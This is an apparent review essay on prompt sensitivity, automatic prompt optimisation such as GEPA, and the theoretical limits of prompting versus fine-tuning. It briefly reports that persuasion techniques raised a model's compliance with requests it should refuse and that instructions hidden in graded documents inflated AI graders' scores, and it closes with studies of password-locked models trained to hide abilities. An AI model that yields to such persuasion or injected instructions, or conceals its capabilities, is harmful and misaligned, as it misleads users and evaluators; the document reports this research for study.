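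In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried to make the model, rather than the prompt, more stable. An obvious way to do this is to fine-tune the model on many wordings of each instruction, but the wordings interfere with one another during training. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging the updates cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

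One of Sadrieh's two remedies works as follows for each weight:

1. Discard the smallest of the proposed changes.
2. Find whether most of the remaining changes are positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign.

If the changes for three wordings are +3, +2 and −4, ordinary averaging gives about +0.3, while this procedure gives +2.5. The other remedy discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. When Sadrieh used these methods to adjust all the weights of a model, the variation in its results on individual examples fell by nearly half, with little loss of accuracy. Mixing more wordings into the training data raised accuracy most, but did not reliably reduce the variation.

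Combining the same kind of data in a different way reduces prompt sensitivity, which is some evidence that training contributes to it. Half of the sensitivity remains, so conflicting updates are at best part of the cause. Sadrieh also found that, on average, 54% of the variation came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, rather than from some wordings being better overall or some examples being harder. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

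### Tips, threats and expert personas

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, the Wharton researchers who studied the declining value of step-by-step instructions tested two of the best-known prompt tricks, offering models tips and threatening them. Neither significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help. These changes help explain why people keep discovering prompt tricks that later fail in tests.

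*Playing Pretend* tested models on difficult academic questions after assigning them roles such as "You are a world-class physics expert". Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, and an expert role in the wrong field sometimes lowered it. The roles of layperson, young child and toddler often lowered it too. A plausible reason that roles lowered accuracy more readily than they raised it is that a role can keep a model from using knowledge it has but cannot add knowledge it lacks.

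A tip can change the results on individual questions without changing the average score, because the gains and losses cancel. Suppose a tip changes the outcome on 300 of 1,000 questions, and each change is as likely to turn a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong. The expected change in the score is zero, and in a typical run the gains and losses will differ by about √300 ≈ 17 questions, or 1.7 percentage points. Someone who tries the tip on ten questions may well see an improvement of 10 or 20 percentage points, and someone who happens to look only at the questions it helped will see many successes.

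Some of the swings come from chance rather than the prompt. If a model answers a question correctly half the time whatever the prompt, and a researcher asks it 25 times with a tip and 25 times without, the two success rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 3% of the time. A benchmark with 200 such questions would produce around seven of these apparent effects. Retesting those seven questions would show which effects are real, and most would shrink.

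An earlier replication study reached similar conclusions with other prompts. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, picked 750 questions by hand from five reasoning benchmarks, because many published questions contain errors. They tested five techniques on six models from that time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus:

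| Technique | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert role | +1%, not significant |
| Emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | +1%, not significant |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0%, not significant |
| Description of the user as very educated or very uneducated | −1% for each, not significant |
| Repeating the question | significant gain for the two Llama 3 models only |

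The original paper on emotional appeals claimed a relative improvement of 115% on one benchmark. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the original researchers had tried 11 appeals and reported results for whichever worked best. The average improvement across all 11 was 4.42% on that benchmark and 2.58% across all benchmarks.

The replications have limits too. The original paper on expert roles mainly reported that a judge preferred the resulting answers, which could be true even if they were no more accurate. In the test of "Let's think step by step", models were free to write out their reasoning without the instruction, which is the baseline problem that Ariel and colleagues described. A non-significant result also does not prove that an effect is zero. With about 4,500 answers per technique, a true gain of two points from expert roles would be hard to exclude, although the drastic improvement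 promised in the original paper would have been obvious.

Social cues in a prompt can still affect how a model responds. In another Wharton study, researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to do things it is supposed to refuse. It complied 72.0% of the time when the request used classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or commitment, compared with 33.3% for control requests. A prompt can presumably change a model's willingness to comply more easily than its knowledge. The effect may also be weaker in newer models. In about 40,000 grading trials, the same group hid instructions in documents to influence the grade. GPT-4o-mini and other older, smaller models gave scores nearly 20 points higher on average, while scores from most frontier models barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was vulnerable to some long insertions.

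### Choosing the best of many prompts

The 115% figure is an example of the prompt-hacking that Morris warned about. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compare the practice with p-hacking, where researchers adjust their statistical analysis until the result counts as significant. They are mainly concerned with researchers who use language models to analyse data, and who could keep rewording the prompt until the model's analysis supports their hypothesis. They call this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes".

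The best of many prompts can look better than it is, even if nobody cheats. If a researcher writes 20 prompts that each have a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on a separate set of 100 questions, the highest score will probably be above 60% by chance.

1. Chance moves each score up or down. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.
2. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
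3. The best prompt should therefore score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%.

The researcher's apparent nine-point improvement is entirely due to chance, so the winning prompt would score about 60% on a new set of questions. With 1,000 questions in each set, the winner would have scored about 63%. Using the same questions for every prompt also reduces the exaggeration, because an unusually easy set then raises all the scores together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.75, the expected exaggeration falls by half, to about 4.6 points.

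The same reasoning applies to studies that measure sensitivity by the gap between the best and worst prompt. If ten formats each had a true accuracy of 60% and were each tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, chance alone would produce an average spread of nearly 5 points. Sclar and colleagues tested every format on the same questions, so chance should have contributed less than that to their median spread of 7.5 points, and it could not have produced a spread of 76 points.

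Kosch and Feger want researchers to register prompts in advance, record every change and repeat each prompt to check that the output is stable. But their main advice about using language models for most data analysis is "just don't do it", partly because they think prompt-hacking is harder to uncover than p-hacking when outputs vary from run to run. This advice goes too far, because random variation is a reason to run a prompt many times and report how often each result occurs. *Global Automation Atlas* offers a workable alternative. It publishes the agreement between its original labels and those from three other wordings, so readers can see how much the labels depend on the wording. When the aim is to find the best prompt, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking that prompt on new questions, which would have exposed the illusory nine-point difference.

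Holtzman and Tan's reply that a better prompt reveals a real capability does not help here, because all 20 prompts are equally good.

### Whether sensitivity is evidence about models

Holtzman and Tan suggest a reason why prompts are brittle. A language model learns from text by countless authors, and it predicts better if it can infer who is writing and why. A prompt often gives it little to go on, so it may use details that people consider meaningless. Holtzman and Tan imagine a model whose training text contained correct answers to mathematics problems 80% of the time after a well-placed comma and 40% of the time after a misplaced one. For that model, the comma would be useful evidence of whether a correct answer follows. On this view, brittleness is a nuisance for prompt engineers but helps scientists study models, since every change in the output is a clue to what the model infers.

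Some of the evidence fits the idea that a model uses a prompt to infer what kind of author to imitate. If so, giving it the role of a toddler should lower accuracy, and it often did. Adding explicit directions also reduced prompt sensitivity in code writing, as expected if that sensitivity comes from a lack of context. Questions about medical images may work the same way, because asking whether something is absent can hint at what the questioner expects.

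Other results are hard to reconcile with it. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one size of Google's Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of the next larger size by 46. Both sizes belong to one model family, and it is hard to think of anything about the author that only one of them would infer from "lacks". Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on others, though models trained on similar web text should draw similar conclusions from a formatting detail such as a colon. Large spreads remained even when the prompt included more examples, which provide more context. Where strict scoring caused the variation in accuracy, as it did for Gemma 2, the variation is little evidence of what the model inferred from the prompt.

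The reply is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about some prompt effects but a poor general account of prompt sensitivity. Any test of it should also rule out explanations made up afterwards, because people can always invent a reason why a comma might matter. Olmo 3's training text is public, so researchers could count how often correct answers follow a particular format in that text, use the counts to predict which formats will help the model, and only then run the prompts.

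## Prompts found by automatic search

If small changes in wording can raise a score, a program can look for them faster than a person can. Some early programs used gradients to adjust the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) points out that this often takes a lot of computation and does not work on closed models. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) needed only text. It showed a language model some solved examples, had it propose instructions that fit them, scored the proposals and kept the best. Google's OPRO had a model repeatedly propose new prompts based on earlier scores. Stanford's DSPy extended the search to programs that call a model several times, and one of its optimisers, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and worked examples together.

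### How GEPA revises a prompt

Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt at a task to a score, although the attempt also leaves a readable record of reasoning, search queries and error messages. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed a search that uses this record. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Score a short starting prompt on a fixed set of validation examples, and put it in a pool.
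2. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples. Record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any comments from the scoring program.
3. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, and ask it for a better prompt that includes any specialised facts about the task.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples, and discard it if the score has not improved.
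5. Otherwise, score it on all the validation examples and add it to the pool.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average validation score.

A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts that score best on particular examples. Suppose prompt A solves the first two of three validation examples, B solves only the third, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A solves the first example and also solves the second. It then picks A to revise with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score. Across four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

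One of the tasks, PUPA, shows what the revisions look like. A trusted model has to rewrite a user's request so that a more powerful outside model can help without receiving any private information. The score combines the quality of the final answer with how much of that information leaked.

| Prompt | What it contained | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A brief request for a privacy-preserving version of the query | 82.26 |
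| Candidate 2 | Generalise or leave out names, places, dates and links, and explain the changes | 90.99 |
| Candidate 4 | Also say when a character is fictional, and write "an interdisciplinary health minor" for the course code "HHV" | 94.44 |
| Candidate 5 | Also write "a client" for a named company, and describe a country without naming it | 94.67 |

Most of the gain came from spelling out what counts as private. The last step in the table added 0.23 points on 111 validation examples, too little to show that the new rules helped.

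### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Both started from Qwen3 8B. A run is one attempt at a task, including its scoring.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO, 24,000 runs | GEPA | GEPA's budget in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
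| IFBench (exact instructions about the output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

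The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. Over their full budgets, GRPO used about six times as many runs as GEPA on average. GRPO scored higher on AIME, but its lead was only nine answers out of 150, since the models attempted each of the test's 30 problems five times.

The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was largest, its feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a number. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the lead came from changing prompts instead of weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about such comparisons in general. It distinguishes what a method can make a model do, how efficiently the method searches, and what the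 feedback contains. It also cites a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive overall but GRPO did better on some tasks.

GRPO's settings could matter too. In the main comparison, it trained only a small set of added weights, but the gap was similar in a separate test on a version of HoVer where it trained all the model's weights.

### Replications and failures in 2026

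In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Bohe Chen (2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks and reproduced the large gain on HotpotQA, where Qwen3 8B rose from 40.33 to 63.33. But on AIME, Qwen3 8B scored 47.33 with the starting prompt, 20 points above the original figure. This difference between the two set-ups is larger than the improvement either GEPA or GRPO had made on AIME.

Chen then removed GEPA's diagnosis of errors, which seems to be its cleverest part. The simplified program, much like APE, shows a model a few random examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt and keeps the best so far. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, it matched GEPA's average score with 55% fewer runs. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA, but the simple search made up the difference on other tasks. The tie comes from a single trial, and Chen gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a small one had produced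 weak results, which favors the simple search. Even so, on some tasks most of the benefit seems to come from proposing and testing prompts, with little from diagnosing errors.

GEPA did not improve HotpotQA scores in another replication. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek scored 0.6 points lower with GEPA's prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. For Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line starting prompt unchanged after 1,220 scored calls. A handwritten prompt lowered both models' scores by more than two points.

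The two experiments differed in setup as well as in models. In the original experiment, the system had to search Wikipedia, and GEPA's prompt was mostly advice about what to search for next. Giummarra and colleagues put ten paragraphs, including the two relevant ones, directly into the prompt, so the system had nothing to search for.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Giummarra and colleagues then examined every question on which DeepSeek's result had changed. Eighteen answers had gone from wrong to right. In 12 of them, the model had originally used up its 4,096 tokens without giving a final answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically right but in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty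 mathematics. They did not report the same check for Qwen, so its gain may have a different cause.

Some searches improve the prompt little or not at all. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions only where a human adviser had done so. After about 8,000 scored calls, GEPA had accepted no revisions. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from prompts that had already been carefully developed by hand. It improved two accuracy measures by only 1.5 and 2.8 points and made the prompts about 4.5 times as long.

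Training also did better when the task changed over time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted Qwen3 8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA quickly raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after it revised the prompt for biology. This loss is easier to repair than forgetting in the weights, because a saved copy of the financial prompt could be reused. GRPO was better at learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia, which is harder to do with a prompt of limited length.

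So GEPA does best when the starting prompt leaves out something that a few sentences can supply and the feedback helps identify what is missing. HotpotQA met both conditions when run with a search engine, but it did not meet the first when the prompt already contained the right paragraphs.

### Readable rules and Star Trek

GEPA's HotpotQA prompt contains advice that a person could have written. The advice is that if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should be for the region's population. This is a claim about the task, and anyone can check it by comparing search results with and without the advice.

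Automatic search can produce text that is readable but not a general rule. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA to optimize the prompt of a command-line agent. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first batch of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons named after individual tasks, and some lessons appeared to include details copied from those tasks. The 103-line prompt made the agent worse at new tasks.

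Other successful prompts have no obvious connection to their task. In 2024, Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi of the software company VMware tested 60 combinations of prompt phrases on each of three open models, using school mathematics questions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead*, they found no consistent pattern, and a prompt written by an automatic search nearly always beat the best one they had assembled by hand. One winning prompt told the model to plot a course through turbulence and find "the source of the anomaly", in the style of Star Trek. Another was a rule for deciding whether the sum of two numbers is even.

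IEEE Spectrum suggests that the model did better because it took on the role of Captain Kirk. This is a guess made after the result. The prompt's lead may also be partly luck, since a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores. If the role matters, speeches by other starship captains should help about as much, and more than a gardening manual with the same vocabulary.

A search that chooses tokens only for their effect need not produce readable language. In 2024, Rimon Melamed and colleagues reported that many ordinary prompts have "evil twins", strings that people cannot understand but that make a model respond in much the same way. This finding supports Holtzman and Tan's warning against assuming that models interpret words as people do. An instruction that makes sense to people may also work for reasons other than its meaning, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn about a model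 by reading its best prompts.

An odd prompt can still lead to an explanation. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to the prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME without changing the task. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, gave the length of the Nile and described how dolphins sleep. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The team read the answers and found that the model had usually copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of replacing it with its result. The original prompt contained the same placeholder but did not cause this problem, so the drop seems to have come from the combination of the trivia and the placeholder. Replacing the placeholder with a filled-in example would test this.

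### Do optimised prompts work on other models?

Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. The largest gain, 27.7 points, was again on HotpotQA. This makes sense if the prompt mostly describes how to search Wikipedia, since that doesn't depend on the model.

Other studies found that optimised prompts transfer less reliably between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and a prompt could help when moved from one model to another but not when moved the other way. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 transfers on chess puzzles, of which 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. In *No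 Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually also improved results on Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, but by less, and in a few cases they made results worse. *APO-DD* (2026) found that some prompts tuned for one model scored below the starting prompt on another.

Results are better for models that read images. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested prompts from three such models on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. All of them scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that a rival method had optimised directly on Qwen3.5-4B, though a prompt that the paper's own method found on that model did best.

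A string optimised without regard to meaning can be much more fragile. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used 20 training prompts to search for a suffix that would make a model answer in German. The suffix found for the two-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 worked on 90% of those prompts and 73% of new ones, but on the nine-billion-weight version it worked on 5%. A plain request for German would be very unlikely to fail this way. However, suffixes found for small Qwen and Llama models worked 95% of the time on a related model of similar or smaller size, and Melamed and colleagues also reported that their unreadable strings transfer between models, so an unreadable string is not always tied to one model.

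One plausible reading is that instructions about the task transfer well to other models, while corrections for one model's tendencies do not. The HotpotQA result fits this reading, as does the remark in *Surrogate Fidelity* that a prompt adapted to one model's failures generally does not fix another's. None of these studies tested the idea by sorting instructions into the two types beforehand and predicting which would transfer.

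### The scoring measure

Battle told IEEE Spectrum that people should stop optimising prompts by hand and instead "just develop a scoring metric" and let the model do the optimising. Simon Willison, in *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead*, a blog post named after the article, called this possibly the biggest abuse of the word "just" he had ever seen, objecting that working out which prompt is better is still one of the hardest problems in generative AI.

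Mathematics questions with known answers make this difficulty easy to miss, but even there GEPA partly learned what the scoring program would accept. Han and Kim (2026) looked for such side effects in a preregistered study of GEPA and two other optimisers, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* On HotpotQA, the optimised prompts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 points, but they reduced the frequency of valid citations, which the prompt required but the score did not measure, by 11 to 42 points.

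Most of that loss occurred because the new prompts led models to reason before writing the required output, and a 200-token limit cut many of them off before they gave an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared. The models were still breaking an explicit instruction about output format, but the score did not reflect this. Han and Kim's finding is narrower than the one they had predicted, but it supports Willison, because a person had to decide that format and citations mattered and then count them separately.

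Some goals are hard to express as a score. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), people wrote prompts for image generators, and in one condition GPT-4 automatically rewrote them. The rewriting slightly improved logos, for which many results are acceptable. But when people were trying to reproduce a particular picture, the rewriting removed a substantial part of the benefit of using a better image model. This rewriting involved no search, but a search with the wrong score would have the same problem and would optimize more persistently for the wrong goal.

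### Search and the charge of shallowness

A search that tries prompts and keeps the best one improves results without a hypothesis, and Chen's experiment suggests that this is often enough. Critics can fairly say that such a result adds nothing to our understanding of the model. The Star Trek prompt, for example, scored higher, but its score gave no reason to expect the same from any other prompt or model.

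GEPA is a harder case because each revision begins with a written diagnosis of what went wrong. But the search tests each prompt as a whole, and a long prompt may contain dozens of instructions, so a higher score does not show which of them were responsible. To find out, a researcher would have to delete instructions and measure the change on new questions. Deleting them one at a time would not be enough, because GEPA's prompts repeat instructions. The HotpotQA prompt contains more than one warning against rephrasing the original question, so removing one might change nothing even if the advice is essential.

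*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared optimised prompts from several search methods, models and benchmarks, and found that gains and failures depended consistently on the types of edit and task. The analysis is observational, so the next step would be to make those edits deliberately and see whether the predicted gains appear.

Even rules that pass such tests would answer only part of the criticism. Most of the readable rules that GEPA finds are about the task rather than the model, such as how to look for a second document, what counts as private, or whether an answer needs a degree sign. These rules can be true and useful, and their success shows that the model can follow them, but they reveal little about why it failed without them. The honey prompt led to something closer to a finding about the model, but only after people read the outputs and asked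 what had gone wrong. Search is a good source of hypotheses for prompt science if someone then tests them.

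## What training can do that prompting cannot

If no prompt makes a given model do a task, a program that searches for prompts will fail, and someone has to change the model's weights. Several teams have tried to prove which tasks prompting cannot make a model do, mostly for models far simpler than a chatbot. Others have studied the question experimentally, by hiding abilities in language models and comparing ways to get them back.

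### A prompt as evidence about a coin

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Bayesian account of learning from examples, in which training gives a model its starting assumptions and a prompt only supplies evidence.

They trained small networks to predict sequences of 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A network makes the smallest average error on such data if it starts with every bias equally likely and updates after each flip. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal prediction is

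p(next flip is heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

So 8 heads and 2 tails give 9/12, or 0.75.

Someone might want this predictor to treat every coin as having a 0.2 chance of heads. A prompt of three tails gives a prediction of 1/5, but a single head would raise it to 2/6. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads gives 20/100, and another head would raise it only to 21/101. With a long enough prompt, the predictor can come as close as anyone likes to treating every coin as having the same chosen bias.

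No prompt can make it expect a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely. After the prompt, the weight on each possible bias *b* is proportional to

bʰ × (1 − b)ᵗ

This curve never has more than one peak, but matching the target requires two. The table compares the ideal two-coin predictor with the original predictor, without a prompt and after a prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails.

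| Flips seen after the prompt | Two-coin target | Original, no prompt | Original, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Without a prompt, the predictor starts well but later overshoots, because it still assigns some probability to coins that nearly always land heads. With the balanced prompt, it assigns almost all of its probability to a fair coin.

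Genewein and colleagues tested this on a one-layer Transformer and a recurrent network. They also tried soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of tokens and need not match any of them. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the ideal predictions, but no six-flip prompt did. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts helped but fell short, even with 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights reached the ideal in both networks. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, also reached it in the Transformer, the only network they tried it on.

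The result depends on the training data. If a predictor were trained only on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, its posterior over the bias would still have two peaks after a balanced prompt. Genewein and colleagues also describe predictors that read the start of a prompt as a program specifying the mixture, though they call this construction artificial. It seems less artificial for a language model, since a prompt can say "the coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8" and a capable model may act on it. The coin predictor has only two tokens, so its prompts can't include such a statement.

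The Bayesian account implies that a prompt cannot teach a substantially new task, which is a more relevant limit for chatbots. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model. According to *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), the Bayesian account does not predict which prompts will work best, even for near-ideal predictors.

### What a prefix can do to attention

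Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive a limit from the fact that a head's attention weights must add up to one. Text placed in front of the input takes a share *a* of the attention but leaves the input's own scores alone, so for each position *j* in the input

new attention on position j = (1 − a) × old attention on position j

Suppose an attention head divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three words. If a prefix takes half of that attention, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. The head's output becomes a blend of its old output and a contribution from the prefix. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores, making the head attend to different words.

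The equation is exact only for a layer whose input vectors the prefix has not already changed, which in practice means the first layer. The prefix changes the first layer's output, so it can affect attention in later layers, though Petrov and colleagues show that fine-tuning can change attention there more freely.

One experiment used prefix-tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input at every layer and so is more powerful than a text prompt of the same length. A one-layer model first learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0% on the same task. The model had learned to pick out the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

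Prefixes did much better when the model already had the right skills. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting digits in either order, and adding one or two to every digit) with no signal to show which task was wanted. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a new combination, sorting and then adding one, but only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a smaller model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%.

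This fits Gao and Gao's finding that no number of examples taught Qwen3 to label words by a property it did not already represent. But Petrov and colleagues are cautious about larger models. They say that prompts "may not" be able to teach new tasks, and that they mostly studied toy problems. A large pretrained model has many skills to combine, so a task that looks new to a person may not require a new skill.

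### Limits on prompts made of ordinary text

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prompts made only of tokens. In their set-up, the weights are fixed, one prompt has to serve for every question in a task, and success means giving the exact answers a high enough probability. For the limits on what prompts can do, they classify prompts by how their length grows with the length of the answers:

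prompt length ≤ c × (answer length)ᵈ

Here *c* and *d* are constants, so a prompt may be long but not astronomically long.

Their first result is that finding the best prompt within such a limit is NP-hard, which means that a method that did it efficiently for every model and task would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is just as hard in general, even for a task with one question. GEPA can still find a useful prompt, because this hardness describes the worst case, but no practical search is guaranteed to find the best one every time.

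Prompts much shorter than the answer (*d* below 1) have little effect on long answers, because their influence fades as the model writes. There are also far fewer short prompts than long answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000¹⁰⁰ answers of a hundred tokens. Each prompt can make at most one answer more than 50% likely, so for a given question, almost all of these answers have no ten-token prompt that makes them that likely.

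Prompts much longer than the answer have the opposite problem. If the prompt is long enough, the model pays hardly any attention to the question except its last token, so it treats questions of the same length that end in the same token almost identically. Yu and colleagues conclude that "no scaling law exists for hard prompts", meaning that longer prompts do not keep improving results as more training data does. But the limit depends on the model, and it may be beyond the lengths people use, since they routinely get good answers to questions about long documents. In some models, a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems.

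Yu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of examples needed to guarantee that a prompt's success rate carries over to new questions. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and they prove that in the worst case no formula could do much better. The formula is far too strict for practical use. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, it requires more than 3.5 million examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rates on the examples and on new questions differ by at most 5 points. GEPA chose its privacy prompt using 111 validation examples, and the result still held on test questions.

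### One model that can compute anything

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove something that sounds like the opposite. There is a single Transformer of fixed size that can compute any function a computer can, given the right prompt. In technical terms, prompting is Turing-complete. The proof goes as follows:

1. Write the function as a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The only instructions are to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current digit is 0 or if it is 1, and stop.
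2. Encode the program as a prompt, and put the input after it.
3. Choose the Transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out one instruction after another, recording each step in its chain of thought.
4. Read the answer off the end of that record.

The written steps are necessary because a Transformer that answers immediately cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited room to write, and "hardmax" attention, which puts all of a head's attention on the highest-scoring position.

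The conflict with Petrov and colleagues disappears once the claims are written out:

- Qiu and colleagues: there are weights *w* such that, for every computable function, some prompt makes the model compute it.
- Petrov and colleagues: for the weights *w* that a particular training run produced, there are functions that no prefix makes the model compute.

Both can be true, just as some machines can run any program while a pocket calculator cannot. The coin predictor is like the calculator because its training never gave it a way to read programs.

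Yu and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues' Transformer is specially constructed. But they also prove that no Transformer of the kind they study, even a specially constructed one, can give every possible set of answers to certain questions, so the construction doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. The form of attention seems to matter more. Yu and colleagues use the ordinary kind, in which every position gets a share. Suppose the key word in a question scores 10 points higher than every other token, which makes its weight e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. Among 1,000 other tokens, it gets 96% of the attention, but among a million it gets 2%. With the hardmax attention that Qiu and colleagues use, it gets 100% however long the prompt is. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write out its work, while Yu and colleagues score the exact answer.

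Qiu and colleagues' theorem shows that prompting has no inherent limit. But the model's weights determine what a prompt can do, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights like those in the theorem.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

An evaluator cannot use proofs about toy models to determine whether a real model lacks an ability or merely failed to show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using models whose hidden abilities they knew. They fine-tuned each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

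Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many the team used.

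Reinforcement learning without demonstrations also worked in many cases, but it needed the locked model to succeed occasionally. On mathematics, a locked model that imitated a very weak model hardly ever produced a right answer to reward, so training made much less progress.

Fine-tuning had created these locks, so it may have been unusually good at undoing them. In a toy task, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they didn't specifically try to make the locks resist it.

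In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on ordinary password-locked models and a new kind with a stronger lock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models with the stronger lock. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access, but their results do not support a simple ranking of the two methods, because prompting was enough for the multiple-choice questions.

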